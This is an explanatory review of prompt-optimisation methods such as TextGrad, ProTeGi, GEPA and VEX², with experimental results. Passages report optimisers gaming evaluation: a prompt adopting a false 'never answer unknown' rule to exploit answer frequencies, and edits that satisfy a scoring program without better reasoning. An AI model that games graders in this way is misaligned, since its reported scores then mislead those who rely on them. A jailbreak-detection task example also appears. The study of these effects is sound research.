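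Bai and colleagues propose VEX² ("verbal exploration–exploitation"), a method that needs no training. It asks a language model to plan how to use all the remaining attempts instead of writing a single lesson. After each failure, the model receives the task, the rules of the environment, a record of every failed attempt and the number of attempts left. It lists what it can conclude from the record and several plans for solving the task. It then divides the remaining attempts among the plans and writes guidance for the next attempt. If that attempt fails, it divides the remaining attempts again.

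In one WebShop task, the agent had to buy a foundation in the shade MN4. It found a product in that shade, but the purchase failed. With Reflexion, it tried a product without MN4 and then returned to the original product four times. With VEX², the agent kept the shade, which had been available, and reconsidered the product. It planned to use three of the five remaining attempts on a different product for sensitive skin, two on rechecking the first product's options, and none on repeating the same purchase. The next attempt succeeded. In the sea salt task, with VEX², the agent tried other products and succeeded on the fourth attempt.

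VEX² was the only method in the study to score above plain retry in all six settings.

| Environment and model | Plain retry | Reflexion | VEX² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 93.9% |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 87.0% |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 84.1% |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 51% | 61% |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39% | 55% | 56% |
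| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50% | 46% | 58% |

The gains over plain retrying were clearly above zero for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 nano in both environments, but not for GLM-4.7-FlashX. Compared with Reflexion, the method made little difference for GPT-5.4 nano and more for the other two models, so it seems to be most useful where ordinary reflection is least effective.

The software passes the planner's whole response to the agent but doesn't check that the agent follows the plan. VEX² also gives the planner the full record of every failure and the number of attempts left. The experiments test these features and the division of attempts only together, so the division may not be what helps. The method used between 1.6 and 4.1 times as many tokens as plain retry. On WebShop with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, it used about 95,000 tokens per request, compared with 39,000 for plain retry.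 The difference would allow many more plain retries than the six in the comparison.

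## TextGrad: passing written criticism backwards through a system of prompts

Reflexion writes lessons for further attempts at one task. Many applications run the same few prompts on thousands of tasks, feeding each prompt's output into the next. A wrong final answer may therefore be caused by a prompt several steps earlier. TextGrad, a 2024 system, tries to find and fix such prompts with a procedure modelled on how neural networks learn.

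### Gradients and the chain rule

In ordinary training, the loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is. The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as a weight increases. Suppose a network has a single weight *w* and computes *h* = 2*w*, then *y* = 3*h*. The target is 10, and the loss is *L* = (*y* − 10)². With *w* = 1, the output is 6 and the loss is 16.

The chain rule gives the gradient by multiplying the effects of the separate steps, starting from the loss:

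d*L*/d*w* = d*L*/d*y* × d*y*/d*h* × d*h*/d*w* = −8 × 3 × 2 = −48

The minus sign means that a higher weight would give a lower loss. Gradient descent therefore moves the weight a little in that direction:

new *w* = *w* − step size × gradient

With a step size of 0.01, *w* rises to 1.48 and the loss falls from 16 to about 1.3. Backpropagation does the same calculation for a whole network. It works back from the loss layer by layer and finds the gradient for every weight in one pass.

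This doesn't work for prompts, because a prompt is text and can't be raised by 0.01. Companies that sell access to a model also usually don't reveal the internal numbers the calculation needs.

### Criticism in place of a gradient

In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) replaced the number with a written criticism, which they called a textual gradient. Their method, ProTeGi, runs a prompt on 64 labelled examples and collects the mistakes. It shows a model the prompt and four mistakes at a time, and asks for reasons the prompt could have caused them. For each reason, it asks the model for an improved prompt, and it also collects two paraphrases of each new version.

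Some of these edits are bad. One prompt was meant to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its own rules. It missed a message that asked for common child grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project. The criticism was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks, and the new prompt was for detecting messages about child grooming, which is a different task.

ProTeGi therefore uses beam search, which keeps several candidate prompts at once. In each of six rounds, it samples eight successors of each prompt it has kept, tests them and keeps the best four. To save money, it first tests every candidate on a few examples, then runs more tests on the promising ones.

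The most useful comparison is with a search that also used GPT-3.5 and produced the same number of candidates by rewording prompts at random. Over 12 runs, ProTeGi averaged 81% accuracy at detecting jailbreaks, and random rewording averaged 76%. ProTeGi led by only one or two points on hate speech, sarcasm and false political statements. Scores on all four tasks peaked after about three rounds. Pryzant and colleagues think this may be because the prompts began to fit the training examples too closely.

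### TextGrad's algorithm

ProTeGi can criticise only a prompt that produces the final output directly. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to systems with any number of steps. *Nature* published a version in 2025.

TextGrad treats a system as a graph in which each piece of text, such as a prompt, question, intermediate result or final answer, is a variable. A connection runs from each variable to every variable that a step produced from it. The user marks which variables the software may change and describes the role of each one, such as "system prompt to the language model".

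The software first runs the system and evaluates the result. The evaluation can come from a model, a set of tests or a scientific simulator. The backward pass then starts at the final output and visits the variables in reverse order. If *M* is the model that writes the criticism, and a step used variable *v* to produce *w*, then

criticism of *v* = *M*(*v*, *w*, criticism of *w*)

In words, the request is: here is what went in, here is what came out, here is what was wrong with what came out, so how should the input change? If several steps used *v*, TextGrad makes this request for each of them and joins the replies into one text. It does the same when it runs a prompt on a batch of tasks. Finally, an update step rewrites the variable:

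new *v* = *M*(*v*, joined criticism of *v*)

A system with *n* connections needs at most *n* extra calls to write the criticism, plus one for each variable it updates. The instructions forbid the critic from proposing a new version and warn the rewriter that the feedback may contain errors. Criticisms are combined by joining their texts, so contradictory ones don't cancel as opposite numerical gradients do when added. Both reach the rewriter, which has to decide between them.

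### From a wrong total back to the first prompt

In one of the paper's sample questions, the model had to count the vegetables in a list of three yams and one each of six others. The answer is 9, but the model counted the yams as one item and replied 7.

Suppose a system splits this task between two prompts. The first is "List the vegetables in the question", and the model writes seven names. The second is "Count the items in the list", and the model answers 7. The table shows what a backward pass might produce, in order.

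| Variable | Criticism |
|---|---|
| Final answer | It is two too low because the three yams counted as one. |
| Second prompt | It should ask for the sum of the quantities, not the number of entries. |
| List | It should give the quantity of each vegetable. |
| First prompt | It should ask for a quantity next to each name. |

TextGrad derives the criticism of the first prompt from the criticism of the list, much as the chain rule computes the gradient for *w* from the gradient for *h*. After the update, the first prompt reads "List each vegetable with its quantity" and the second "Add up the quantities", and the system can reach 9. Neither new prompt mentions yams, so both should also help with questions about fruit or furniture.

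In practice, the criticism can be misguided. In another example from the paper, the model correctly counted eight animals, but the evaluation still recommended a shorter reply so that the program checking the answers would run faster. TextGrad passed this advice back to the prompt. A rewrite can also remove instructions that were working. *FlowBot* (2026), which also starts from the final step, asks its critic to list what works well and should be kept in the prompt.

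### Improving one answer

TextGrad has two different uses. In the first, the variable is the answer to a single problem, and the software improves it while the user waits. When a model evaluates the answer, this closely resembles Self-Refine.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this on hard programming problems from LeetCode, a site for practising job interviews. GPT-4o solved 23% of them in one attempt, 31% with Reflexion and 36% with TextGrad. Reflexion and TextGrad each had five rounds, and Reflexion also had a worked example in its prompt. TextGrad's critic received the results of some tests as outside feedback. LeetCode judged the final programs with hidden tests. The experiment didn't include five retries without feedback, so it can't show how much of TextGrad's 13-point gain came from having more attempts.

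On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, GPT-4o's score rose from 51% to 55%, or about eight of the 198 questions, with no outside feedback. OpenAI had reported 53.6% for the same model without TextGrad. The method revised each answer three times and then took a majority vote over all the versions. Voting alone often helps, as it did in Huang and colleagues' maths experiment, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues didn't compare their result with a vote over independent answers. On two smaller tests, the gains were three questions in machine learning and four in college physics.

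The other two applications used feedback from scientific software. In one, GPT-4o edited the written formulas of small molecules, guided by a simulation of how strongly each would bind to a protein and a score for how much it resembled a usable drug. Both measures improved for all 58 proteins. In the other, it adjusted the priorities in radiotherapy plans for five prostate cancer patients, and the simulated doses matched the clinical goals better than those from the plans doctors had used. Nobody made the molecules or treated patients with the new plans.

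### Improving a reusable prompt

In TextGrad's second use, the variable is a prompt that will serve for many tasks, so the cost of the criticism is a one-off.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used GPT-4o to improve prompts for the cheaper GPT-3.5. Each of 12 rounds used three training questions, and the software kept a new prompt only if it scored better on separate validation questions. The baseline framework, DSPy, instead added up to eight solved examples to the prompt.

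| Task | Starting prompt | DSPy | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 77.8% | 84.9% | 91.9% |
| Sorting words | 76.7% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| Grade-school maths | 72.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

TextGrad matched the examples on two tasks and beat them on one, and its prompt took less compute to run because it contained no examples. Combining the two on the maths problems gave 82.1%, so they seem to provide mostly the same help there.

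The starting maths prompt already included an instruction to think step by step. The final one added advice to restate the problem, break it into smaller steps and recheck each calculation. This advice is sensible but general, and GPT-4o might have suggested it without seeing any mistakes. The experiment didn't test having GPT-4o rewrite the prompt without criticism, so it doesn't show that the backward pass produced the gains. Later work, including *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025), has questioned the comparison with gradients. GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, and newer models tend to check their arithmetic without being told to.

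### The other inputs to the same step

A step usually has several inputs, and the right change to one can depend on the others. In the vegetable example, a critic that sees only the list might suggest listing "yam" three times, while a critic that sees only the second prompt might suggest adding an instruction to sum the quantities. Either change could work with a matching change to the other input, but if both are made, the prompt will call for summing quantities that the list doesn't include.

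Wang, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *How to Correctly Do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-Based Agentic Systems*, argue that TextGrad has this flaw. In ordinary calculus, the effect of one input on a result depends on the current values of the other inputs. Their version of the rule therefore includes them:

criticism of *v* = *M*(all inputs to the step, *w*, criticism of *w*)

Their main example is a system that judges whether a politician's statement is false. Five prompts each produce a hint about the statement, such as how the speaker's party would view it, and a sixth prompt combines the hints. One statement was that nobody could make even half the poverty level on the federal minimum wage of $7.75. The system accepted the claim, but the correct label was "lie". A critic given the statement and all five hints identified that the minimum wage was $7.25 and the claim was wrong,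 and recommended hints that reflected this. A critic given only the party hint recommended a stronger statement of the party's support for raising the minimum wage, which had no bearing on whether the claim was true.

The objection applies more to TextGrad's published formula than to its software. The sample prompts in TextGrad's appendix give the critic the whole exchange with the model, including the question. The software does criticise one input at a time, whereas Wang and colleagues ask for changes to all the hints together.

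They tested the parts of their method on this task, using GPT-4o mini to run the system and GPT-4 Turbo to write the criticism and the new prompts. The table gives average accuracy, with standard errors over five runs where available.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 71.2% ± 3.2 |
| Only one of the six prompts may change | 67.7% |
| The rewriter sees failed examples but no criticism | 66.0% ± 2.8 |
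| The critic doesn't see the other inputs | 63.2% ± 4.1 |
| The system accepts every rewrite | 49.2% ± 5.0 |

Hiding the other inputs lowered accuracy by 8 points, but runs varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. The restricted critic also couldn't see the politician's statement, so it had less information than TextGrad's own critic would. Only the validation check, which rejects a rewrite unless it scores better than the current prompts, had a clear effect. Without it, accuracy was no better than a coin toss. Many rewrites evidently made the system worse, whereas in numerical training, small steps along an accurate gradient reliably reduce the loss.

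The paper also reports much larger leads over TextGrad, such as 93.2% against 78.2% on grade-school maths. These are comparisons of whole systems. The new method improved three linked prompts, while TextGrad started from one general prompt and sometimes failed to learn the required answer format. On programming tasks, the two scored about the same, at 27.8% and 27.6%.

*ADOPT* (2025) goes further in the same direction. A model first analyzes the whole workflow to work out how the final output depends on a step, and then writes criticism for that step.

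### Loss of detail in long chains

A model also rewrites the criticism at each step backwards. It can keep everything and add its own comments, or shorten the text and risk dropping the useful part.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems*. They lengthened a four-step system for writing programs to 20 steps by adding stages that tidied the code or its documentation without changing what the code did. TextGrad's feedback grew from about 2,000 tokens to more than 32,000, roughly doubling with every four steps added. Having a model summarise the feedback along the way kept it short but made it vague. For example, a message that named an undefined variable became advice to improve the code's quality. The share of steps that improved their output after receiving summarised feedback fell from 36% in the four-step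 system to 5% in the 20-step system.

The pattern was similar for single answers to nested counting problems, such as counting the screws in bags inside boxes inside crates. As the nesting increased from one level to five, the feedback grew from 3,000 tokens to over 40,000. With summaries, accuracy fell from 84% to 28%.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If a message of *B* tokens holds at most κ bits of useful information per token, and each rewriting keeps a fraction α of it, then after *k* rewritings the useful information is at most

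κ × *B* × α^*k*

If each rewriting keeps 80%, for example, about 11% is left after ten rewritings, and preserving the original amount would take a message about nine times as long. The formula assumes a constant rate of loss, which may not hold, since a good summary could keep the one line that matters. The lengthened system was also artificial, because most of its extra steps had nothing to do with the errors.

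### Local criticism instead of a backward pass

Chen and colleagues' alternative, Textual Equilibrium Propagation, avoids sending criticism through the chain. In the first of its two phases, each step gets its own critic, which scores the output for qualities such as clarity, completeness and consistency. The step keeps revising until its scores settle or it reaches 20 rounds. In the second phase, the software makes small edits to each prompt, guided by the correct final answers, and runs the system again. A model then combines the feedback from both phases into a new prompt, which the software keeps only if the validation score doesn't fall.

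As the programming system grew from four steps to 20, the share of steps that improved fell only slightly, from 37% to 33%. The method also scored highest on four standard tests, though sometimes by a small margin.

| Test | Measure | No optimisation | DSPy | TextGrad | Local method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, medical questions | Accuracy | 57.3 | 60.3 | 57.0 | 62.0 |
| STARK-PRIME, medical search | Rank of the right result | 39.8 | 41.4 | 41.3 | 42.7 |
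| HotPotQA | Overlap with the right answer | 33.9 | 44.9 | 24.9 | 48.7 |
| BigCodeBench, programming | Programs passing tests | 34.2 | 33.8 | 35.7 | 39.0 |

TextGrad lowered the HotPotQA system's score by 9 points. The systems in this table have only two to four prompts to optimise, so long chains can't be the main reason. The evidence about depth comes from the artificially lengthened systems.

Local criticism isn't enough by itself. A step's output can be clear, complete and consistent but useless to the next step, and a critic that looks at only one step can't detect this. The HotPotQA score fell to 22.3 without the second phase, well below the score with no optimisation, and was about 37 without the first phase.

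On PubMedQA, the local method used 1,902 tokens per round and TextGrad used 1,856. When the researchers doubled the length of the system, the local method used 2,587 and TextGrad used 4,224. But the local method runs for 20 rounds in the first phase and 40 in the second by default, so its total token use depends on how many rounds a user needs.

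## Testing whether written criticism works like a gradient

TextGrad often improves a prompt, but the improvement may have nothing to do with gradients. Asking a capable model for better instructions, or trying many versions and keeping the best, may be enough. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (December 2025), by Daniel Melcer and colleagues at Northeastern University and Amazon, tested the gradient analogy by deliberately breaking parts of the procedure and checking whether the results got worse.

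### What the analogy predicts

A real gradient depends on the target answer. In the earlier example, a network with the weight *w* = 1 produced 6 when the target was 10, and a gradient of −48 raised the weight to 1.48. If someone had recorded the target as 2 by mistake, the gradient would have been +48, which would have lowered the weight to 0.52 and moved the output further from 10, to 3.12. If written criticism works the same way, criticism based on false answers should make a prompt worse.

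A network trained for a long time on a few examples starts to memorise them. Its score on those examples keeps rising while its score on new ones stalls or falls, which is called overfitting. If the examples have false answers, the network memorises those too. If written criticism works like a gradient, prompts should show the same pattern after enough updates.

TextGrad imitates the chain rule by criticising the output first and then the prompt that produced it. If this structure helps, TextGrad should improve prompts more than a single request for a better prompt does.

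### The experiment

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, answered the questions, wrote the criticism and rewrote the prompts. The three tests were GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, and Web of Lies and Multistep Arithmetic, both from BIG-Bench Extra Hard. In Web of Lies, characters make claims about one another's honesty, and the solver has to work out whether three of them tell the truth. In Multistep Arithmetic, the solver has to do a calculation using newly defined mathematical operators.

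Each run began with a plain prompt such as "Answer the given multiple choice question" and updated it ten times, each time using three of 30 training questions. In the gradient-like version, the model described how the answers should improve, then how the prompt should change to produce such answers, and then wrote a new prompt. In the one-step version, the model received the same evaluations and wrote the new prompt directly.

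Melcer and colleagues ran each version with and without validation. Without validation, every new prompt automatically replaced the old one. With validation, the model wrote three candidates at each update, and the software kept the best one only if it scored higher than the current prompt on a separate set of 50 questions. Validation uses many more tokens, so they ran each set-up 30 times without it and five times with it.

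To create false answers, the researchers marked the next option as correct in GPQA, made up a random answer in Web of Lies, and added a random whole number between −10 and 10 to the answer in Multistep Arithmetic. Each question kept the same false answer throughout, so there was something consistent to learn. In another condition, the model saw no answers and had to invent its own criticism.

### False answers and missing answers

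False answers caused no significant loss on any test. The table gives p-values for the runs without validation. A p-value is the chance of seeing a loss at least as large as the measured one if the change made no real difference. Because each test had four comparisons, the researchers counted a loss as significant only if the p-value was below 0.0125.

| Compared with true answers | GPQA | Web of Lies | Multistep Arithmetic |
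|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, gradient-like | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| False answers, one-step | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| No answers, gradient-like | 0.95 | below 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| No answers, one-step | 0.87 | 0.002 | 0.95 |

Removing the answers did hurt performance on Web of Lies. A false answer may be better than none because it still contains some information. Claude tended to reply "unknown" too often on these puzzles, and even a random answer usually includes a definite yes or no, which suggests that definite answers are possible. A critic with knowledge of the subject may also detect that the supplied answer is wrong and still give sensible advice. Melcer and colleagues didn't test either explanation. The second would be another difference from a numerical gradient, which is computed from the label even when the label is wrong.

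Each comparison without validation had a 79% chance of detecting a large loss, defined as a gap of 0.8 standard deviations between average scores. This chance, called statistical power, was only 12% for each comparison with validation. The validated runs are therefore very weak evidence that false answers are harmless. The other runs are fairly good evidence against a large loss, but they could easily have missed a small one.

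An older study, *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), found much the same with different models. It used GPT-4 to improve prompts for Llama 2 70B. In one condition, the researchers flipped Llama's answers before choosing the examples, so GPT-4 had to explain mistakes that Llama hadn't made. The resulting prompts did about as well as usual on three of four tasks and slightly worse on the fourth. GPT-4 also tended to repeat the same few criticisms whatever the mistakes were. Ma and colleagues concluded that it was relying on its prior knowledge of the task.

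The choice of examples can still matter a lot. In *STEVE*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to improve prompts for GPT-3.5 and compared criticism of wrong answers with criticism of right ones. The table shows average accuracy over three runs. Their full method, STEVE, criticises only wrong answers and also checks each new prompt on questions the original prompt got right.

| Version | Grade-school maths | StrategyQA | Counting objects |
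|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 76.3% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Criticism of right answers only | 76.5% | 86.8% | 76.1% |
| Criticism of all answers | 82.5% | 90.1% | 87.1% |
| Criticism of wrong answers, no check | 84.1% | 91.5% | 92.2% |
| STEVE | 86.2% | 93.2% | 95.7% |

Criticism of right answers either didn't help or was slightly harmful. This is compatible with the finding that false labels did no harm, because a critic given a false label still has an apparent failure to explain, but it has nothing to fix when the answer is right.

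### One step or three

The gradient-like version, which uses a chain of separate criticisms, clearly beat the one-step version only on Web of Lies without validation (p = 0.004). On Multistep Arithmetic, the one-step version may have been better, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The other comparisons showed no significant difference.

Each system had only one prompt, so this is a limited test of TextGrad. The experiment shows that splitting the criticism of a single prompt into stages usually adds little, but it didn't test whether criticism can be used to find the faulty step in a longer chain.

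Melcer and colleagues also ran tests without the training questions. When the model only rephrased the starting prompt, scores didn't improve. When it rewrote the prompt "to improve its output quality and accuracy", still without seeing a question or a mistake, scores rose significantly on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic. This comparison, which the TextGrad experiments lacked, suggests that some of the improvement from optimised prompts comes from what the model already knows about writing instructions. But examples did help, as the gradient-like version did better than the rewrite without examples on Multistep Arithmetic, and on Web of Lies when there was no validation.

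### A hundred updates

To look for overfitting, the researchers extended training to 100 updates, or ten passes through the same 30 questions, with five runs per test. The score on those questions was about the same after the tenth pass as after the first. Training on false answers didn't teach the model to give them. Thirty answers would easily fit in a prompt, so lack of space can't explain why the model didn't memorize them. It seems to have written general advice instead of recording particular answers.

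In other experiments, repeated updates eventually made prompts worse. In one run by Xu and colleagues, TextGrad-style updates based on failures raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 74.1% to 88.9%, but after 12 updates it had fallen to 73.2% and the prompt had grown to more than 1,000 tokens. Pryzant and colleagues had seen a similar early peak with GPT-3.5.

Xu and colleagues call this over-specialisation, because the prompt gained elaborate procedures for hard questions that confused the model on easy ones. This differs slightly from the overfitting that Melcer and colleagues were looking for, in which the training score rises while the test score falls. A long, cluttered prompt could lower both. The models also differ, and GPT-3.5 is much worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at following long instructions. A later comparison in the STEVE paper used GPT-5.4 mini, and the full method beat TextGrad by 8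 and 10 points on two hard symbolic tasks but by at most half a point on maths and programming. That comparison didn't repeat the test of how scores change from update to update.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, did find the more usual kind of overfitting. They ran six optimisers, not including TextGrad, with 20 training questions per task. Methods that repeatedly revised prompts scored up to 5.6 points higher on the training questions than on new ones. The one method that only generated and ranked prompts showed no gap.

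### The rule against answering "unknown"

Melcer and colleagues traced the origin of a prompt that scored unusually well on Web of Lies. In the run that produced it, a second model judged the answers without seeing the correct ones, while the software separately improved that model's prompt. The high-scoring prompt had eight sections of advice. The researchers tested it with each section removed and with each section alone, and found that the third affected the score. That section was an instruction never to accept "unknown" prematurely, because the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers".

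This is false. In some of the puzzles, the clues don't settle whether a character is honest, and "unknown" is the right answer.

The false rule began with a mistaken critique. In one batch of three puzzles, the model had answered "unknown" for every character. The critic wrote that in one of these puzzles Raymond, Murphy and Sima all told the truth and that careful analysis would have shown it. In fact, the status of one of these three characters couldn't be determined. The next step generalized the critique into a claim that such puzzles have definitive answers, so an incomplete solution means more analysis is needed. The criticism of the prompt repeated the claim, and the rewriter added it as an instruction. Two updates later, the instruction had become a near-total ban, with "NEVER" in capitals.

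Banning the answer "unknown" raised the score because that answer was rarely right. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 40 questions out of 100 and is right about ten of them. Under the ban it loses those ten, but if further work leads it to the right answer on 20 of the other 30, it comes out ten ahead. Melcer and colleagues call this prevalence hacking, since the prompt exploits how common each answer is. Criticism based on the real answer key usually produced more accurate advice, such as to try several approaches before concluding "unknown". But the model often followed this advice only partly, gave up early and scored lower.

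Prevalence hacking alone doesn't count against the gradient analogy, because ordinary training also takes advantage of common answers. But the helpful instruction came from an error about the puzzle, which does count against the analogy. The researchers picked this prompt because it scored so well, so the case shows that such accidents happen but not how often. A prompt like this would also do badly on puzzles where "unknown" was often correct.

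### What validation contributes

Validation can help by rejecting a new prompt that is worse than the current one, or by giving the system several candidates to choose from. In the main experiments, validation clearly helped only on Web of Lies with a critic that scored answers from 0 to 100. It showed no significant benefit in the other set-ups, but with five runs per set-up, the experiments could easily have missed one.

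Melcer and colleagues used that exception to separate the two effects. They made 40 new runs without validation and 15 with validation for each number of candidates from one to five. The improvement over no validation wasn't significant with one candidate, which validation can only accept or reject (p = 0.44), but it was significant with five (p = 0.001). Scores also tended to rise with the number of candidates, though the correlation was fairly weak (0.25, where 1 is perfect).

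Generating more candidates can help so much because each one is another chance to find a good prompt. Suppose 2% of rewrites contain an unusually effective instruction, such as the ban on "unknown". Over ten updates with one candidate each, the chance of producing at least one such rewrite is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With five candidates per update, the chance rises to 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The good prompt must then score well enough in validation to be kept.

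Rejecting bad rewrites matters more in other systems, such as the one for judging politicians' statements. STEVE's check on questions the original prompt got right added 1.7 to 3.5 points. Melcer and colleagues also note that 100 updates should give 100 chances to find a good prompt, yet scores levelled off early in their long runs. Bad rewrites may therefore have cancelled some of the gains there too.

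In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) tested how well a system performs by generating candidate prompts and selecting the best, without written criticism. The method shows a model a few random solved examples, asks it for a prompt, tests that prompt on validation questions and keeps the best one found. The model never sees its failures. On six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, this raised the average score from 50.2% to 61.1%. GEPA, which uses written reflection, also averaged 61.1% but needed more than twice as many rollouts. GEPA scored higher on HotPotQA (65.0% against 59.0%) and on a set of maths problems (64.2% against 59.5%), so criticism may help more on tasks with several steps of reasoning. Most of these scores come from single runs.

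A validation score depends partly on luck, so the more candidates a system tries, the more likely it is to select one that was just lucky. On AIME competition problems, Chen's chosen prompt for GPT-4.1 mini scored 80% on 15 validation questions but 48% on the test. On another set of maths problems, tripling the number of rollouts raised the validation score and lowered the test score. Larger and more representative validation sets reduce the problem, but testing each candidate then takes more computation.

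*SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) cites the Melcer study as a reason to treat prompt optimisation as black-box search, which means trying inputs and comparing scores without knowing how the system works inside. The paper's simplest method gives a model the current prompt and a summary of its errors, asks for three varied rewrites, and keeps the best one if it improves on the current prompt. This method scored 85.5%, 77.5% and 78.0% on three tasks, while a much more elaborate team of agents that wrote code to analyse the errors scored 86.5%, 76.5% and 79.2%. Elaborate diagnosis therefore added little on these tasks, but the comparison doesn't show that feedback is unnecessary, because both methods used information about errors.

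### Format and working habits

Melcer and colleagues think that prompt optimisation mostly improves the format of answers and general habits, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short enough for a length limit, and rarely adds lessons from individual questions. This would explain why false answers do so little harm, since a critic can recommend careful reasoning whether or not the answer key is right.

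*Optimization before Evaluation*, a 2026 paper, describes a model that correctly answered 91 to a grade-school maths problem but mentioned the number 10 later in the same sentence. The scoring program took the last number as the answer and marked it wrong. After optimisation, the prompt included an instruction to highlight the final answer at the end of the response, and the model was marked correct even though its arithmetic hadn't changed.

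Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested three optimisers, including TextGrad, on a starting prompt that told Claude Haiku 4.5 to reply only with a JSON object, a format that other programs can read. The three optimisers' prompts nearly always kept this instruction but also led the model to write out its reasoning first. With a generous length limit, exact-match accuracy on HotPotQA rose from 19.3% to between 54.9% and 63.9%. With a limit of 200 tokens, 14% to 47% of responses were cut off before giving an answer, though average scores were still well above the starting prompt's. Han and Kim didn't test the reasoning separately from the other changes, so it may not account for the whole gain.

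Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for such habits in about 20,000 comparisons of successive prompts. On tasks that require following a sequence of steps, edits that told the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with gains of about 6 points, and edits that added redundant or irrelevant material with losses of about 6 points. Only these two of 60 associations remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They may not be causal, because optimisers usually change several things at once.

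If optimisation mostly gets a model to do things it can already do, it should help little when the model does them by default. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern with Claude Haiku 4.5. Of 72 optimisation runs on four tasks, 49% ended with a lower score than the model got without any optimised prompt. All six methods helped on the one task that required ratings in a structured format, which the model could produce but normally didn't. The best method raised the score on that task from 68.0 to 74.8. On the other three tasks, where ordinary prose was acceptable, the best gain was 1.1 points.

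None of these later studies repeats the false-answer test on a newer model, and Melcer and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for future models. Zhang and colleagues suggest a small check before running a full optimisation. A developer generates 10 to 20 prompts and tries them on 20 held-out questions. If the best prompt gains less than 2 points, further optimisation is unlikely to be worthwhile. The rule correctly separated their one success from their three failures, but four tasks are too few to show how reliable it is.

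## GEPA: improving prompts by reflection, compared with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues designed GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) to search through many candidate prompts, using test scores to decide which to keep. They also compared it with reinforcement learning on the same tasks to test whether learning from written feedback takes fewer attempts than learning from scores.

### The search loop

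GEPA needs a system with one or more prompts, a set of tasks for feedback and a separate set for validation. It scores the starting prompts on every validation task, then repeats these steps:

1. Pick one candidate to improve, and one of its prompts.
2. Run the candidate on three feedback tasks. Record the inputs, reasoning and outputs of each step, the scores, and any text the evaluator produces.
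3. Give all this to a model, which rewrites the prompt.
4. Run the system with the new prompt on the same three tasks, and discard the rewrite if the score doesn't rise.
5. If the score does rise, keep the new candidate and score it on the whole validation set.

When the rollout budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

The evaluator's text differs by task. On HotpotQA, it lists the Wikipedia articles that the system still has to find. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions such as "mention a word at least three times", it lists which instructions the response followed and which it broke. When the model rewrites a prompt, it is asked to include any strategy that should work more widely, and specialised facts about the task, because the system may not have access to those facts later.

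### Choosing which candidate to improve

GEPA identifies which candidate prompts score best on each task. In this made-up example, three prompts are each tested on four validation tasks, scoring 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% | 25% |
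| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

A and C tie for the best score on tasks 1 and 2, A alone is best on task 3, and B alone is best on task 4. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every task and better on one. It then picks A or B at random, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which each is best.

A search that always started from the best prompt would keep rewriting A. B has the lowest average, but something in it solves task 4, and a rewrite might keep that while fixing the rest. The remaining candidates, here A and B, are called a Pareto front.

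Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The average score was 48.84 without optimisation, 54.89 when the search always improved the best candidate, 53.95 when it kept the best four, and 61.28 with GEPA's rule. About half of GEPA's gain seems to come from how it chooses candidates, though some of the difference could be luck. In *When Does GEPA Merge Help?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) reran GEPA on Qwen3 8B with different random seeds and found that test scores had standard deviations of 2 to 5 points. Variation of that size could explain GEPA's 4-point lead over the best-candidate rule on HotpotQA, but less easily its 8-point lead on IFBench.

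### A learned prompt

The HotpotQA system searches Wikipedia, summarises what it finds, and writes a second search query. The starting prompt for that query was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query."

GEPA's prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini is far longer. It explains that the first search often covers only one part of the question, so the second should look for what is missing. One line reads, "Avoid merely paraphrasing the original question or restating known facts from summary_1." In the prompt's example, the summary contains the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the query should name the region, as in "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

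The starting prompt contained none of this advice. The model inferred it from records of earlier searches and lists of the articles those searches had missed.

### How GRPO learns

The reinforcement learning method in the comparison is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula in *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) is

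advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

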